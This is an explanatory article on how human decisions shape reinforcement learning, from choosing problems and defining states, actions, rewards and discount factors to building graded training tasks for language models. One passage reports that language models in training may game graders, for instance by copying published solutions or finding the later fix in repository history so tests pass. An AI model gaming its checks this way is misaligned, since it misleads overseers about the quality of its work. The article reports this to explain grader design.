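# Human input in reinforcement learning, from problem definition to deployment

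## What reinforcement learning is and where people shape it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trial and error. The program, called the agent, tries an action, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total reward over time. Everything that responds to the agent's actions is its environment. In supervised learning, the method behind most image classifiers, people give the program examples labelled with the right answers. A reinforcement learning agent produces its own examples by acting, and nobody has to know the best action in advance.

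Reinforcement learning agents have beaten strong human players at backgammon and Go, and engineers now use the method on robots, recommender systems and language models. People chose the task, decided what the agent could observe and do, defined what counted as success, picked the learning algorithm, and judged when the result was fit for use, though accounts of these successes tend to stress how much the agent worked out for itself. Each of these decisions limits what the agent can learn.

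### From a task to a Markov decision process

Learning runs in a loop. At each step, the agent receives a description of the current situation, called the state, and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward.

An invented example is an agent that heats an office building. Every 15 minutes, it uses the indoor temperature, the outdoor temperature and the time to set the heating to off, low or high. The building's operator wants low energy use and no cold rooms during occupied hours. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) defines the agent as only the decision-making part of a system and the environment as everything else, even a robot's own body. By that definition, the heating agent's environment includes the boiler, the thermometers and the people at their desks.

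The formal statement of such a task is a Markov decision process, or MDP. Abel, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, write it as M = (S, A, T, R, γ):

- S is the set of states. For the heating agent, a state is one combination of the two temperatures and the time.
- A is the set of actions: off, low, high.
- T is the transition function, which gives the probability of each next state after a given action in a given state.
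- R is the reward function, which gives the agent a number after each step.
- γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a reward one step later counts.

"Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier. This holds only roughly for the heating agent, because rooms at the same air temperature can cool at different rates depending on how much heat their walls absorbed earlier in the day.

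A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses an action in each state. Following a policy produces a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions; one day in the office gives a trajectory with 96 actions. The return is the sum of the rewards along the trajectory, with later rewards reduced by the discount factor:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

The agent's task is to find the policy with the highest expected return. Which policy that is can depend on γ, a number that a person chooses. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that heating at 06:00 immediately reduces reward by 3 units but avoids a 5-unit penalty for a cold room at 08:00, eight steps later. With γ = 0.9, the penalty counts for 5 × 0.9⁸ ≈ 2.15 at 06:00. That is less than 3, so the best policy leaves the heating off and the staff arrive to a cold room. With γ = 0.99, the penalty counts for 5 × 0.99⁸ ≈ 4.61, which is more than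 3, so the best policy turns the heating on.

### Taylor's five phases

The standard textbook diagram of the loop shows only an agent and an environment. Matthew Taylor, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, thinks this picture misleads researchers. In *Reinforcement Learning Requires Human-in-the-Loop Framing and Approaches* (2023), he argues that reinforcement learning is fundamentally human in the loop. People decide to tackle a problem, define the states, actions and reward of the MDP before an agent can learn in it, and decide to put the solution to use. He adds that agents usually learn much more slowly when their designers ignore what people already know, and that a research community that overlooks the human role will miss chances to apply its methods.

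He divides a project into five phases. In problem identification, people ask whether the task fits an MDP, whether reinforcement learning can beat the current method, what data or simulators exist, and whether the likely gain justifies the cost. The invented heating agent, for example, might have to beat a timer and a thermostat. In the second phase, people formulate the MDP. Too many actions slow learning and too few rule out the best behaviour, and the reward has to suit both quick learning and the result the business wants. In the learning phase, people choose an algorithm, decide whether to build a simulator, and set the hyperparameters, which are algorithm settings chosen by the user or an automatic search. In the fourth phase, somebody weighs the risks and decides whether to deploy. The fifth phase, maintenance, covers supervision, retraining and changes to the reward when business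 needs change.

Taylor adds a phase for human-accelerated learning, numbered 3′, alongside the learning phase. In this phase, people help the agent directly. For example, a pilot might demonstrate how to fly a plane, or a layperson might tell the agent whether its last action was good or bad. Taylor separates this from phase 3 because human teaching is optional, while choosing an algorithm is not.

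Taylor's table matches five groups of people to the six stages. Specialists in machine learning and reinforcement learning are marked in every stage. Laypeople are marked only in human-accelerated learning, where all five groups can help. All groups except laypeople are marked for the decision to deploy. Business staff and subject-matter experts (people who know the task, though not necessarily reinforcement learning) each appear in four stages, and DevOps staff, who install and run software, appear in three. The marks are Taylor's judgement and are not based on a survey or experiment. His text calls for scientific, business and subject-specific analysis of a candidate problem, but the table marks only two groups for that stage, which seems inconsistent.

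Four assumptions limit the argument. Taylor considers only real-world applications, in which the agent's decisions have effects outside a simulation, so an agent that plays Atari games does not count. He assumes that people with different skills are willing and able to help, even if they make mistakes. He considers only single agents and leaves out help that one agent gives another.

A good deal depends on the assumption that helpers are willing. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu et al., 2026) describes the human supervisor of a learning robot as a bottleneck, because fatigue, delay and cost limit how long and at what scale training can run. Abel and colleagues had the same difficulty in 2017, when using a real person in the loop meant a huge amount of work and slow training. They had someone who knew the task write a program to do the teaching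 instead. Taylor's scheme has no obvious place for such a program, though the person who wrote the program clearly belongs in the scheme.

### Retzlaff's four phases

*Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Retzlaff, Das and colleagues, 2024), a later survey with Taylor among its ten authors, divides the same work differently, into four phases: agent development, agent learning, agent evaluation and agent deployment. The survey adapts existing life-cycle models for software and machine learning. Because it focuses mainly on getting models into use, it drops the stages for requirements and data handling and merges monitoring into deployment.

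That choice almost removes the question of whether to use reinforcement learning at all, and it makes defining the problem one duty of the team that develops the agent. But it gives evaluation its own phase, in which domain experts decide whether the agent is ready, needs more training, or needs a new problem definition. Taylor treats that judgement as part of deciding to deploy. Both schemes let people go back from a later phase to an earlier one.

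The two schemes also differ over who has a say. Retzlaff and colleagues have the customer and the end user decide where and how to use the agent. Taylor's table gives laypeople no part in deployment, so the office workers affected by the hypothetical heating agent could help train it but not help decide whether to switch it on. Taylor also makes human help during learning optional, while the survey describes the learning phase as interactive from the start, with an expert who gives feedback and guidance. Both schemes hold that people matter throughout, but Taylor wrote one and helped write the other, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

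### Two meanings of "human in the loop"

Taylor uses "human in the loop" broadly, to include any human decision that shapes the agent. The phrase also has an older, narrower meaning. In Iyad Rahwan's *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017), the human is an operator inside an automated control process who supervises it and handles exceptions. In reinforcement learning, the narrower sense covers a person who gives input while the agent learns or acts.

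Abel and colleagues define the narrow sense precisely. They place a program between the agent and the environment, and a person can use it to alter the states the agent observes, the actions it sends out and the rewards it receives. This definition excludes design work. If an engineer designs the reward function, the input and output channels and the learning algorithm, then leaves the agent alone except for debugging, Abel and colleagues call the result fully autonomous learning. Taylor sees the engineer's involvement as evidence that the learning was never fully autonomous.

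Both senses of "human in the loop" are in current use. Liu et al. say their robot-training system, AutoSERL, needs no human in the loop, although their title mentions a demonstration. *Exploring Human-in-the-Loop Themes in AI Application Development* (2026) uses the term for assigned roles, decision authority and points of intervention across the whole life of an application, from formulating the problem to maintaining the system. It criticizes earlier studies for reducing the term to a feedback loop inside an algorithm. The abstract by Retzlaff and colleagues uses both senses. It calls reinforcement learning human in the loop even when the agent ends up working alone, and a few lines later it describes human input as entering during learning. Someone who reads that a system learned with no human in the loop can usually conclude only that nobody intervened during training.

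### Is reward enough?

Silver and colleagues give people a much smaller part. They hypothesise that an agent which maximises reward in a rich enough environment will acquire the abilities that people associate with intelligence, including language and social skill. A squirrel that minimises hunger, for example, has to recognise nuts, remember where it hid them and mislead thieves. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, discovered new opening sequences in Go when its only reward was +1 for a win or −1 for a loss at the end of each game. On this view, the emergence of intelligence depends rather little on which reward the agent maximises. Even an agent that earned +1 for each round pebble it collected might have to understand tides, persuade people to help and found a company.

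Taylor accepts that reward can lead an agent to accomplish many tasks, but replies that at present a human has to define the reward function. A footnote in *Reward is enough* supports him. One of the paper's examples is a kitchen robot that maximises cleanliness, and the footnote suggests measuring cleanliness by occasional human inspection.

The positions conflict less than they seem to, because Silver and colleagues ask what could produce intelligence, while Taylor asks what produces an agent that people can use. The pebble collector might become extremely capable, but no operator would trust it to run the boiler. Still, a reward does not in principle need a human author, since no one designed the squirrel's hunger. Taylor allows for this when he says that humans must "currently" define the reward and that agents may one day learn real-world tasks on their own. His argument therefore does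 not support a word as strong as "fundamentally".

Researchers disagree about how much help an agent needs besides its reward. Silver and colleagues would rely on experience over the designer's prior knowledge, but they offer no guarantee about how much experience learning takes. That amount determines whether the approach is practical in a real building. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, report that AlphaProof, a program that proves mathematical theorems, started from around a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated a hundred million more through reinforcement learning. A hypothetical heating agent that makes 96 decisions a day would make 35,040 a year and take about 2,850 years to reach a hundred million. A simulator would shorten the wait, but a person has to decide whether to build one and how accurate to make it.

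Silver and Sutton, who wrote *Reward is enough* with two others, have since described a role for the user. They prefer grounded rewards, which are signals that arise from the environment, to rewards based on what they call human prejudgement, where an expert rates an action without seeing its consequences. They argue that an agent trained on prejudgement cannot discover strategies that the expert undervalues. For the invented heating agent, meter readings and complaints from people who felt cold are grounded, while a manager's opinion of tomorrow's heating plan is prejudgement. They also propose that the user state a goal, such as getting fitter, and that a learned reward function select and combine signals to suit it. The user's satisfaction would serve as a check. A small amount of human data would then steer a large amount of autonomous learning. Taylor asks for something similar at the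 formulation stage but leaves far more of the work to the expert.

Other critics object to the form of the reward. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022) argue against reducing it to a single number. Silver and colleagues hold that one number can represent a weighted combination of goals. That is true, but someone still has to choose the weights, for example by deciding how much energy it is worth using to avoid a cold room. *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (2025) does without a reward function, because using one assumes that the reward fully reflects what users intend. Instead, a person watches the agent and can take over at any time, and the method treats a lack of intervention as approval. This makes the agent more dependent on people during training, and if a supervisor fails to intervene because they are distracted,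 that also counts as approval.

### Does the wide sense say anything?

A sceptic can grant that people supply the reward and still object that the wide sense of "human in the loop" is empty, because a term that fits every system cannot distinguish between them. It would also fit a mechanical thermostat, since somebody chose its set point. Mathewson and Pilarski (2022), in *A Brief Guide to Designing and Evaluating Human-Centered Interactive Machine Learning*, hold that all machine learning systems have humans in their learning loop, some more tightly coupled than others. Taylor builds on their work and concedes that his main claim applies to most machine learning.

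The wide sense therefore fails as a way of classifying systems, and it can also mislead. *Humanwashing* (2026) accepts that systems which improve through people's feedback contain a real loop, but points out that these loops are not designed to provide oversight, and that talk of "the loop" hides large differences in how people and machines are combined. The engineer who set γ for the hypothetical heating agent last spring is in the loop in Taylor's sense, even though she is not watching the boiler tonight.

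The list of decisions is still useful because two of its features are particular to reinforcement learning. First, in supervised learning the data usually exist before training and people can inspect them, but a reinforcement learning agent that learns by acting creates its data as it goes, so whoever chooses the states, actions and reward also influences what data it creates. Second, these choices tend to be hidden in research. Taylor observes that researchers usually assume a fixed, given MDP, while a business has to construct its own. A good benchmark score therefore shows only that an algorithm can solve a problem someone has already formulated.

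It is harder to establish whether neglecting these decisions has held the field back. In 2023, Taylor noted that there had been few successful real-world deployments. At almost the same time, Retzlaff and colleagues listed recommender systems at Netflix and Spotify, video optimisation at Meta, robots at Covariant, and ChatGPT. Neither paper measures how much the human decisions contributed to any success or failure, and Taylor admits that his research questions are difficult to evaluate, let alone benchmark. The reason to study the decisions one by one is that each constrains those that follow.

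| Stage | Decision | Who usually makes it | What it fixes for later stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | Whether to use reinforcement learning, and for what goal | Business staff with reinforcement learning specialists | The budget, and the existing method that the agent has to beat |
| Defining states, actions and time | What the agent observes, what it can do and how often it acts | Specialists with subject-matter experts | The range of possible policies: without a window sensor, the heating agent cannot respond directly to an open window |
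| Setting the reward | What earns or costs reward, and how much later rewards count | Specialists with subject-matter experts and the operator | Which behaviour counts as good during training |
| Choosing the algorithm | The learning method, its hyperparameters, and whether to build a simulator | Specialists | How much experience and computing time learning takes |
| Supplying prior knowledge | Which features, demonstrations or earlier training to give the agent | Subject-matter experts and specialists | Where learning starts and what the agent tries first |
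| Teaching during training | When to give feedback, offer advice or take over | Anyone with suitable skills, including laypeople | Which experience the agent gathers and how it interprets that experience |
| Ordering the tasks | Which easier tasks come first, and when to move on | Specialists and subject-matter experts | What the agent can already do when it meets the final task |
| Testing and deployment | Whether the agent is good enough, and where it may act | Domain experts, business and DevOps staff, end users | The safeguards, and the people who bear the agent's mistakes |
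| Maintenance | Whether to keep the policy, retrain the agent or redefine the task | Developers, at the prompting of operators and users | Which earlier decisions people reopen |

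## Choosing the problem and defining states, actions and time

### Does the problem suit reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning suits problems in which a decision changes later situations. Office heating is one example, because running the boiler at 06:00 changes the temperature at 08:00. If each decision brings its reward immediately and doesn't affect the next situation, a program that only predicts the reward of each option is easier to build and learns faster. Choosing which notice to show on the lobby screen is probably a problem of this second kind.

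The agent also needs an environment where it can make mistakes. *Position* (Park, Margolis and Agrawal, 2024) describes the work of training a robot in the real world, where learning is slow and someone has to keep the robot safe, reset its surroundings after each attempt and check that it isn't earning reward in an unintended way. Training in a simulator and then transferring the learned behavior to a real robot has worked better so far. Without a simulator, a team can start from records of the existing controller, though these cover only the situations that controller encountered.

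The existing controller is also the baseline the agent has to beat. Taylor suggests comparing an agent for an industrial plant with the plant's rule-based controller, or asking how much the agent must learn before the plant is profitable. He asks companies to weigh the impact of a solution against the chance of finding one and the time it will take.

Suppose the hypothetical heating agent could save €6,000 a year compared with the present timer and thermostat, upkeep would cost €1,000 a year, and the team gives the project an even chance of working. Over five years the expected gain is 0.5 × 5 × €5,000 = €12,500, far below a development cost of €40,000. Across 20 similar buildings the expected gain is €250,000, and the project looks sensible if the agent needs little rework for each one. The even chance is the least reliable of these numbers. Taylor thinks it is harder with reinforcement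 learning than with supervised learning to tell beforehand whether the method will work and repay the cost of a first prototype, and he lists guidelines for such estimates as an open problem.

### What the agent observes

An office building has thousands of physical properties, but the hypothetical heating agent receives only three numbers. If the designer leaves out something that matters, situations that call for different actions look identical to the agent. An agent that receives the time but not the day of the week cannot distinguish Sunday from Monday, so it must either heat an empty building on Sunday or leave the staff cold on Monday. During training, its reward levels off below the maximum the task allows, and more training does not help.

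With too many inputs, the agent has to discover which ones matter, and some will correlate with reward by accident. Its learning curve climbs slowly or stays flat from the start.

Most of the systematic evidence comes from simulated robots. In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) used one algorithm, TD3, to train virtual bodies to walk and run, changing one part of the environment at a time. The bodies were the standard benchmarks Hopper (one leg), Walker2D (two legs), HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid. The researchers averaged each result over ten runs with different random seeds.

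Some of the changes added information that the agent could already work out, which mostly affected how fast it learned. Giving the Humanoid the positions of its joints as well as their angles made it learn faster but didn't change its final performance, and the simpler Walker2D barely benefited. A signal for the phase of the stride helped the Hopper learn faster but had no effect on the HalfCheetah. Removing the signals for ground contact lowered the Ant's final reward, but the Hopper, Walker2D and HalfCheetah, which have fewer contact points, did as well without them.

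In one experiment, researchers removed the last layer of a trained policy and used the remaining network's output as the observation for a new agent. To their surprise, the new agent learned as fast as usual at first but levelled off early. Their explanation is that the trained network had specialised in the situations a good policy visits and poorly represented the others that a new agent has to pass through as it learns.

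### What the agent can do

Besides being too large or too small, as the previous section mentioned, an action set can be at the wrong level, Taylor adds. If the actions are too low-level, the agent has to learn things that people could have supplied, and if they are too high-level, it cannot fine-tune its behaviour. If the invented heating agent sets every radiator valve itself, its random early actions rarely achieve anything and the reward stays flat for a long time. If it instead chooses between a weekday programme and a weekend programme, the reward rises quickly and then levels off, because neither programme suits a mild Tuesday in March.

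The number of possible actions grows quickly. Ten valves with three settings each give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations, and five settings each give nearly 9.8 million. *Automated Reinforcement Learning* (Refaei Afshar, Vanschoren and colleagues, 2022) explains that dividing any continuous quantity into finer steps gives more precision but also more actions to choose from.

For robots, the usual choice is between motor torques and target joint angles. With target angles, a simple low-level controller turns the agent's choice into a torque:

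τ = −k_p(q − q̄) − k_d q̇

Here q is the current angle, q̄ is the target and q̇ is the joint's speed, and a person sets the constants k_p and k_d. The joint behaves roughly like a damped spring. Reda and colleagues found that target angles often gave faster early learning than torques but could end at a lower reward. The problem was worst in Walker2D, where a single fixed set of angles that keeps the body standing is easy to find. The reward included a bonus for not falling, so the agent could learn to stand still. They avoided this by first training the agent from more varied starting poses.

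Earlier work on imitating recorded motion had found that target angles gave better speed and final reward. Reda and colleagues suggest that the results differ because a recorded motion already supplies good default angles and because people had tuned the walking benchmarks for torques. The best action set therefore depends on the task and on other choices made in designing the environment.

The maximum strength of an action also matters. Reda and colleagues summarise experiments from 2019 in which Farzad Abdolhosseini multiplied the bodies' torque limits by factors from 0.6 to 1.6. Agents with stronger motors earned more reward, and below a threshold the agent failed to walk. Strong motors also encourage unnatural movement, which may not show up in the reward.

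### How long a time step lasts

If the steps are too long, the agent corrects its mistakes too late. A hypothetical heating agent that decided every four hours would overshoot on sunny mornings, however much it was trained. For some widely used algorithms, very short steps are a more serious problem, even though an agent that can react sooner should never do worse.

Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, explain why. Q-learning estimates Q(s, a), the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts well afterwards. It then picks the action with the highest estimate. If V(s) is the value of the state itself and δt the length of a step, they show that

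Q(s, a) = V(s) + O(δt)

which means that the difference between one action and another shrinks in proportion to the step. In the limit, every action has the same value and Q ranks nothing.

In an invented example, 15 minutes of high heating instead of none changes the return by 0.9, while one second changes it by about 0.001. A network whose estimates are off by 0.05 will rank the 15-minute actions correctly and the one-second actions almost at random. One-second actions also make exploration less effective, because a boiler that switches at random every second produces steady medium heat. In training with such short actions, the estimates for all actions lie close together and the reward doesn't improve.

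Tallec and colleagues found that two standard methods, deep Q-learning and DDPG, a related method for continuous actions, collapsed in this way in experiments with small steps. They had adjusted the discount factor to the step length for these methods too, so short-sightedness does not explain the collapse. To prevent it, they learn V and the difference between actions separately, and divide the difference by δt so that it doesn't vanish. They did not study algorithms such as PPO, which learn only from their current policy's experience and may work better with small steps.

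Reda and colleagues tested step length by making the agent repeat each action for a set number of simulator steps. The agent did best on Hopper and Walker2D with no repetition, on Ant with two steps per action, and on Humanoid with three or four, while repetition made little difference on HalfCheetah. They conclude that very short and very long steps usually hurt performance. However, longer repeats not only slowed the agent's reactions but also meant fewer network updates for the same simulated time, because the agent updated its network once per action. They list a single discount factor, 0.99, and if they used it for every step length, longer repeats also made the agent give more weight to rewards further ahead in simulated time.

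### How far ahead the agent looks

The discount factor applies per time step, so nobody can choose it sensibly without knowing the step length. Suppose the invented heating agent faces a cold-room penalty three hours ahead. With 15-minute steps, the penalty is 12 steps away. It counts for 0.9¹² ≈ 0.28 of its full size at a discount factor of 0.9, and for 0.99¹² ≈ 0.89 at 0.99. To make the agent more responsive, an engineer installs faster thermometers and shortens the step to one minute, but leaves the discount factor at 0.99. The same penalty is now 180 steps away and counts for only 0.99¹⁸⁰ ≈ 0.16, so the agent largely neglects it.

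Tallec and colleagues give the rule of thumb that an agent looks about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead, where γ is the discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.99 that is 100 steps, which is 25 hours with 15-minute steps and 100 minutes with one-minute steps. To keep the horizon fixed in real time, the designer raises the discount factor to the power of the new step length divided by the old. Changing from 15-minute to one-minute steps gives 0.99^(1/15) ≈ 0.99933, which weights the penalty by 0.89 again. The designer also needs to scale rewards that accrue over time, such as the cost of energy, by the step length.

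If the discount factor is too low, the agent learns quickly but settles on short-sighted behaviour. The learning curve may still look fine if it plots the discounted return, which gives little weight to the later rewards the agent neglects. If the factor is at or near 1, the return sums rewards over a very long period, so the effect of any one action is hard to isolate. A factor this high also magnifies other design errors. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) trained PPO agents on 19 simulated control tasks and found that with a factor of 1 they often diverged drastically, though mainly when the observations also left out the remaining time.

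### Where episodes start

Training usually runs in episodes, and the designer decides what state each one begins in. If every episode begins the same way, the agent learns quickly, but only about the situations that follow from that start. A hypothetical heating agent whose episodes always began at 18 degrees on a Monday would not learn how to heat a building that had cooled to 9 degrees over the holidays.

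Reda and colleagues tested the effect of widening the range of joint angles at the start. A Walker2D policy trained and tested from nearly identical poses scored about 2,459. The same policy scored 199 when tested from poses spread over half of each joint's range, while a policy trained on that wider spread scored 1,793 in the same test. For the HalfCheetah, however, the narrowly trained policy did slightly better than the broadly trained one even when tested from the full range of poses, perhaps because the body comes to rest in much the same position however it lands.

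Training from a wider range of starting states slowed learning and lowered the final score for most bodies. A narrow range therefore tends to produce the best-looking learning curve even though it generalises worst, and a team will find this fault only if it tests the agent from starting states not used in training.

Producing varied starting states takes work. Park and colleagues point out that if a designer randomly shifts the contents of a simulated dishwasher, most of the plates end up inside one another. Engineers use task-specific tricks, such as dropping objects into a bin and letting the simulated physics settle them.

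### When episodes end

An episode can end because of an event in the task, such as a fall, or because it reached a time limit. Pardo and colleagues showed that many researchers had confused the two. They distinguish tasks with a real deadline from tasks that continue indefinitely, which the designer splits into episodes only to give the agent more varied experience.

When the deadline is part of the task, the agent needs to know how much time is left. One published example has two states. In state A, the agent can wait for no reward or jump to state B for a reward of 1, but every further step in B gives a reward of -1 and there is no way back. The best plan is to wait in A and jump on the last step. An agent that doesn't know how much time is left cannot follow that plan because it can't tell which step is the last, so the best it can do is never jump.

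The same fault produces a recognisable pattern on larger tasks. PPO agents with and without a clock often improved together at first, and then the ones without it levelled off. As agents improve, they survive until the time limit more often and so collect more contradictory experiences. Agents with a clock also learned to exploit the deadline. The Hopper, for example, learned to throw itself forward at the end of its time.

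That dive is a mistake if the Hopper is supposed to keep going. For tasks without a real deadline, the cure lies in how the algorithm updates its value estimates. After each step it moves its estimate for the old state towards

y = r + γV(s′)

where r is the reward and V(s′) the estimated value of the next state. If the task itself has ended there is no future, and y = r. The common error is to use y = r when only the training clock has run out. Suppose the invented heating agent trains in one-day episodes that end at midnight, the last reward is −0.2, and the building is so cold that the estimated value of continuing is −6. With γ = 0.99 the correct target is −0.2 − 5.94 = −6.14. The wrong target is −0.2, which makes a freezing building at midnight look nearly as good as a warm one.

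With this correction, a Hopper that had trained only on episodes of a few hundred steps hopped for at least a million steps, about two hours of simulated time. Reda and colleagues later found that the same correction significantly improved TD3's results, especially for the Ant and HalfCheetah, which reach the time limit most easily.

Designers can also end an episode early, for instance when a robot falls. Otherwise, most of the agent's experience may come from states where it can no longer succeed. But if the rule for ending episodes is too strict, the agent never practises recovering from a stumble.

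### Environment shaping

Park and colleagues call all of this work environment shaping when its purpose is to make a task easier to learn. They distinguish it from modelling, which tries to describe the task as it really is. If E_ref is the modelled task and f the set of changes, the designer's problem is

maximise over f: J(π*; E_test), where π* is the best policy for f(E_ref)

J is performance and E_test is a separate, unshaped version of the task. The agent learns in the shaped version, but only its performance in E_test counts, because otherwise a designer could succeed by making the task trivial.

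To see how much shaping matters, they used three tasks from IsaacGymEnvs, a widely used set of robot simulations: a robot hand that manipulates an object, a humanoid, and a four-legged robot called Anymal that follows speed commands. They removed one design choice at a time, retrained the agent and scored it in the unshaped version of the task. Higher scores are better, but scores can't be compared across columns.

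| Design choice removed | Hand | Humanoid | Anymal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38,777 | 7,554 | −45 |
| Detailed reward (only a sparse one left) | 0 | 5,237 | −2,789 |
| Action design | 21,530 | 67 | −2,499 |
| Observation design | 2,114 | 0 | −2,656 |
| Early termination | 0 | 705 | −43 |
| Varied starting states | 0 | 5,735 | −17 |
| Varied goals | 141,155 | not given | −2,516 |

Each task fails without several of these choices, but which ones varies by task. The humanoid's action design only scaled its joint torques, yet removing it lowered the score by 99%. Removing other choices did no harm or even helped. Park and colleagues write that early termination significantly improved all three tasks, but Anymal did as well without it. The hand's score more than tripled with a single goal, probably because the agent had specialised in the one goal that the unshaped test also uses. The table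 doesn't show the spread across seeds, so small differences such as Anymal's mean little.

They also tested whether a designer could improve the components one at a time. Starting from an unshaped task, they ran a search that switched single components to the human design, one after another, whenever the switch helped. On all three tasks, the search could get stuck in a poor combination that no single change improved. Escaping required changing at least two components together, and sometimes four.

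This was the situation in 2024. Results from three simulated robots cannot establish the position paper's larger claim that shaping is the main obstacle to wider use of reinforcement learning, but they do quantify how much standard benchmark scores depend on how people formulated the tasks.

### Handing the design to a language model

*DeLF* (2024) used a language model to turn a plain description of a task into code for its observations and actions. Park and colleagues used Eureka, a program that has a language model write reward functions, to design other parts of the Anymal task. With GPT-4 and five rounds of 16 candidates, it matched human designers when it designed one component at a time, scoring 0.967 for observations and 0.982 for actions, against 0.973 for the human design. The score fell to 0.196 when it had to design the reward and observations together, and GPT-4 failed to produce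 working code when it had to design all three components.

Two years later, Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra (2026) had more success with joint design in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models*. Their system, LIMEN, gives a language model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) a description of the task and the simulator's variables. The model writes two short programs, one to compute the observations and one to compute the reward. LIMEN uses them to train PPO agents with three seeds, records how often the agents succeed, and stores the result in an archive that keeps designs of different sizes and complexity. The model then receives an earlier design, the best designs so far and recent failures with their error messages, and writes a new design. One search tries 30 candidates, costs $3 to $11 in language-model fees and takes one to seven hours on a graphics processor.

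LIMEN was tested on three grid puzzles and two simulated robots, and the best design for each task was retrained with ten new seeds. The retrained agents succeeded 99%, 99% and 85% of the time on the puzzles, 45% on a robot arm tracking a moving target and 48% on a robot dog recovering from shoves. Searching over the reward alone gave 19% and 1% on the two harder puzzles, where the standard observations did not encode how objects relate to one another. Searching over the observations alone gave 0% on the arm, where the agent could see enough but rarely got any reward to learn from.

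Joint search was the only method that didn't fail badly on any task, but it wasn't always the best. Reward-only search did better on the arm, reaching 70%. Jaswal and colleagues attribute this to the large observations that the model writes when nothing limits it. For the easiest puzzle, where an agent only has to pick up an object, the observation contained 174 numbers.

The feedback matters. Thirty designs the model wrote independently averaged 2.1% and 0.8% on the two harder puzzles, and even the best of them fell well short of LIMEN's. Luck also affects the results. Of five searches on the hardest puzzle, two found designs with success rates of 76% and 69%, while three never passed 10%; the 85% comes from a single search. The arm's best design scored 67% during the search but 45% on retraining, a drop to be expected when a program picks the best of 30 noisy results.

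People still made many of the choices. Jaswal and colleagues fixed the actions, the episode length and the discount factor (0.99 for the puzzles and 0.97 for the robots). They also decided what counted as success, such as an average error below 2 centimetres for the arm. They note that the search becomes much harder when nobody can supply such a measure. The observation programs read exact simulator values that a real robot might not have. In a selective overview of automated reinforcement learning, Refaei Afshar and colleagues also observe that people typically define states, actions and time steps by hand.

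### Building tasks for language-model agents

Companies that train language models now do this design work on a commercial scale. For an early 2026 article in the newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI, Barber and Denain gathered accounts from 18 people at AI laboratories and at start-ups that sell training environments. Several of these people have a stake in the market they describe, and most of the article's figures are their estimates.

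For people who build reinforcement learning tasks for language models, an environment is the set of actions the model can take and everything that determines their effects, such as files, software and a simulated website. A task is a prompt that states a goal, plus a grader that scores the attempt. For a programming task, the builders might take a version of a code repository that fails some of its tests and ask the model to fix the fault. The grader then reruns the tests. For office work, they might build a copy of a spreadsheet program, ask for a table of revenue by region and compare the result with a reference solution. Where no exact check exists, a second language model can grade the attempt against a written list of criteria. One copied application can support hundreds of tasks, while a code repository often supports only one.

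One founder told Barber and Denain that laboratories look for work that is both valuable and quantifiable, so the founder expects rapid growth in tasks such as filing expense reports and updating customer records. Mathematics and programming came first because their answers are easy to check.

Builders then have to set the difficulty. Common training methods compare several attempts at the same task and reinforce the better ones, so the model learns nothing from a task it always or never solves. Several interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2 or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. At 2%, the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts is 1 − 0.98⁶⁴ ≈ 73%. At 0.1%, it is about 6%, and most of the computing time is wasted. A success rate of zero may also mean that the task is impossible, so a careful builder has another person solve it without seeing the answer. Once the model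 succeeds around 70% of the time, a laboratory might replace the task with harder ones.

Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee put a faithful copy of a product like Slack at around $300,000. The start-up Mechanize estimates that a laboratory spends about $2,400 on computing for each task during training, so a faulty $200 task can waste twelve times its price in computing. Faults are common. One laboratory researcher complained of hastily generated website copies that are too buggy to be useful, and others found it easier to hire experts than to check the experts' work.

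Interviewees worried most about the grader. A model may look up a published solution, or search the repository's history for the later change that fixed the fault, and the tests will pass either way. Builders find and close such shortcuts over many rounds. A solution that passes without shortcuts can still be poor, because many different programs satisfy the same tests and some are much better engineered than others.

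## Writing a reward function and checking it

### Fitness and reward

A grader that accepts a copied solution gives full reward for work its builders did not want. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) distinguishes what the designer wants, which it calls "fitness", a term from evolution, from the "reward" the agent receives. Fitness scores an agent's whole history of behaviour, while reward only drives its learning. For the invented heating agent, fitness might be the operator's verdict on a whole winter, including the fuel bill, the complaints and the state of the boiler. The reward has to be calculated every 15 minutes from the readings of a meter and some thermometers.

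With the two separated, reward design becomes a search for

r* = the r that maximises E[F(h)]

where h is the history that a given agent produces while it learns with reward function r, F(h) is the fitness of that history, and E is the average over the environments the agent should cope with. By this definition the best reward depends on the learning algorithm as well as on the task, and it may differ from fitness itself.

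Singh and colleagues tested this in a simulated grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. Fitness was the number of steps on which the agent was not hungry, and a meal satisfied hunger for one step. Drinking did not increase fitness directly, but a thirsty agent could not eat. After drinking, the agent had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again on each step.

They tried 3,240 reward functions on agents that learned by Q-learning for 75,000 steps. Each function assigned one number to each combination of hunger and thirst. A function that rewarded being fed and gave zero otherwise did very poorly. The best function gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, −0.01 for hungry but not thirsty, 1.0 for fed and thirsty, and 0.5 for fed and not thirsty. The difference of 0.04 between the first two numbers is a small penalty for thirst, and every function that beat the best one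 that ignored thirst had such a penalty. With larger penalties, the agent was thirsty less of the time but had lower fitness.

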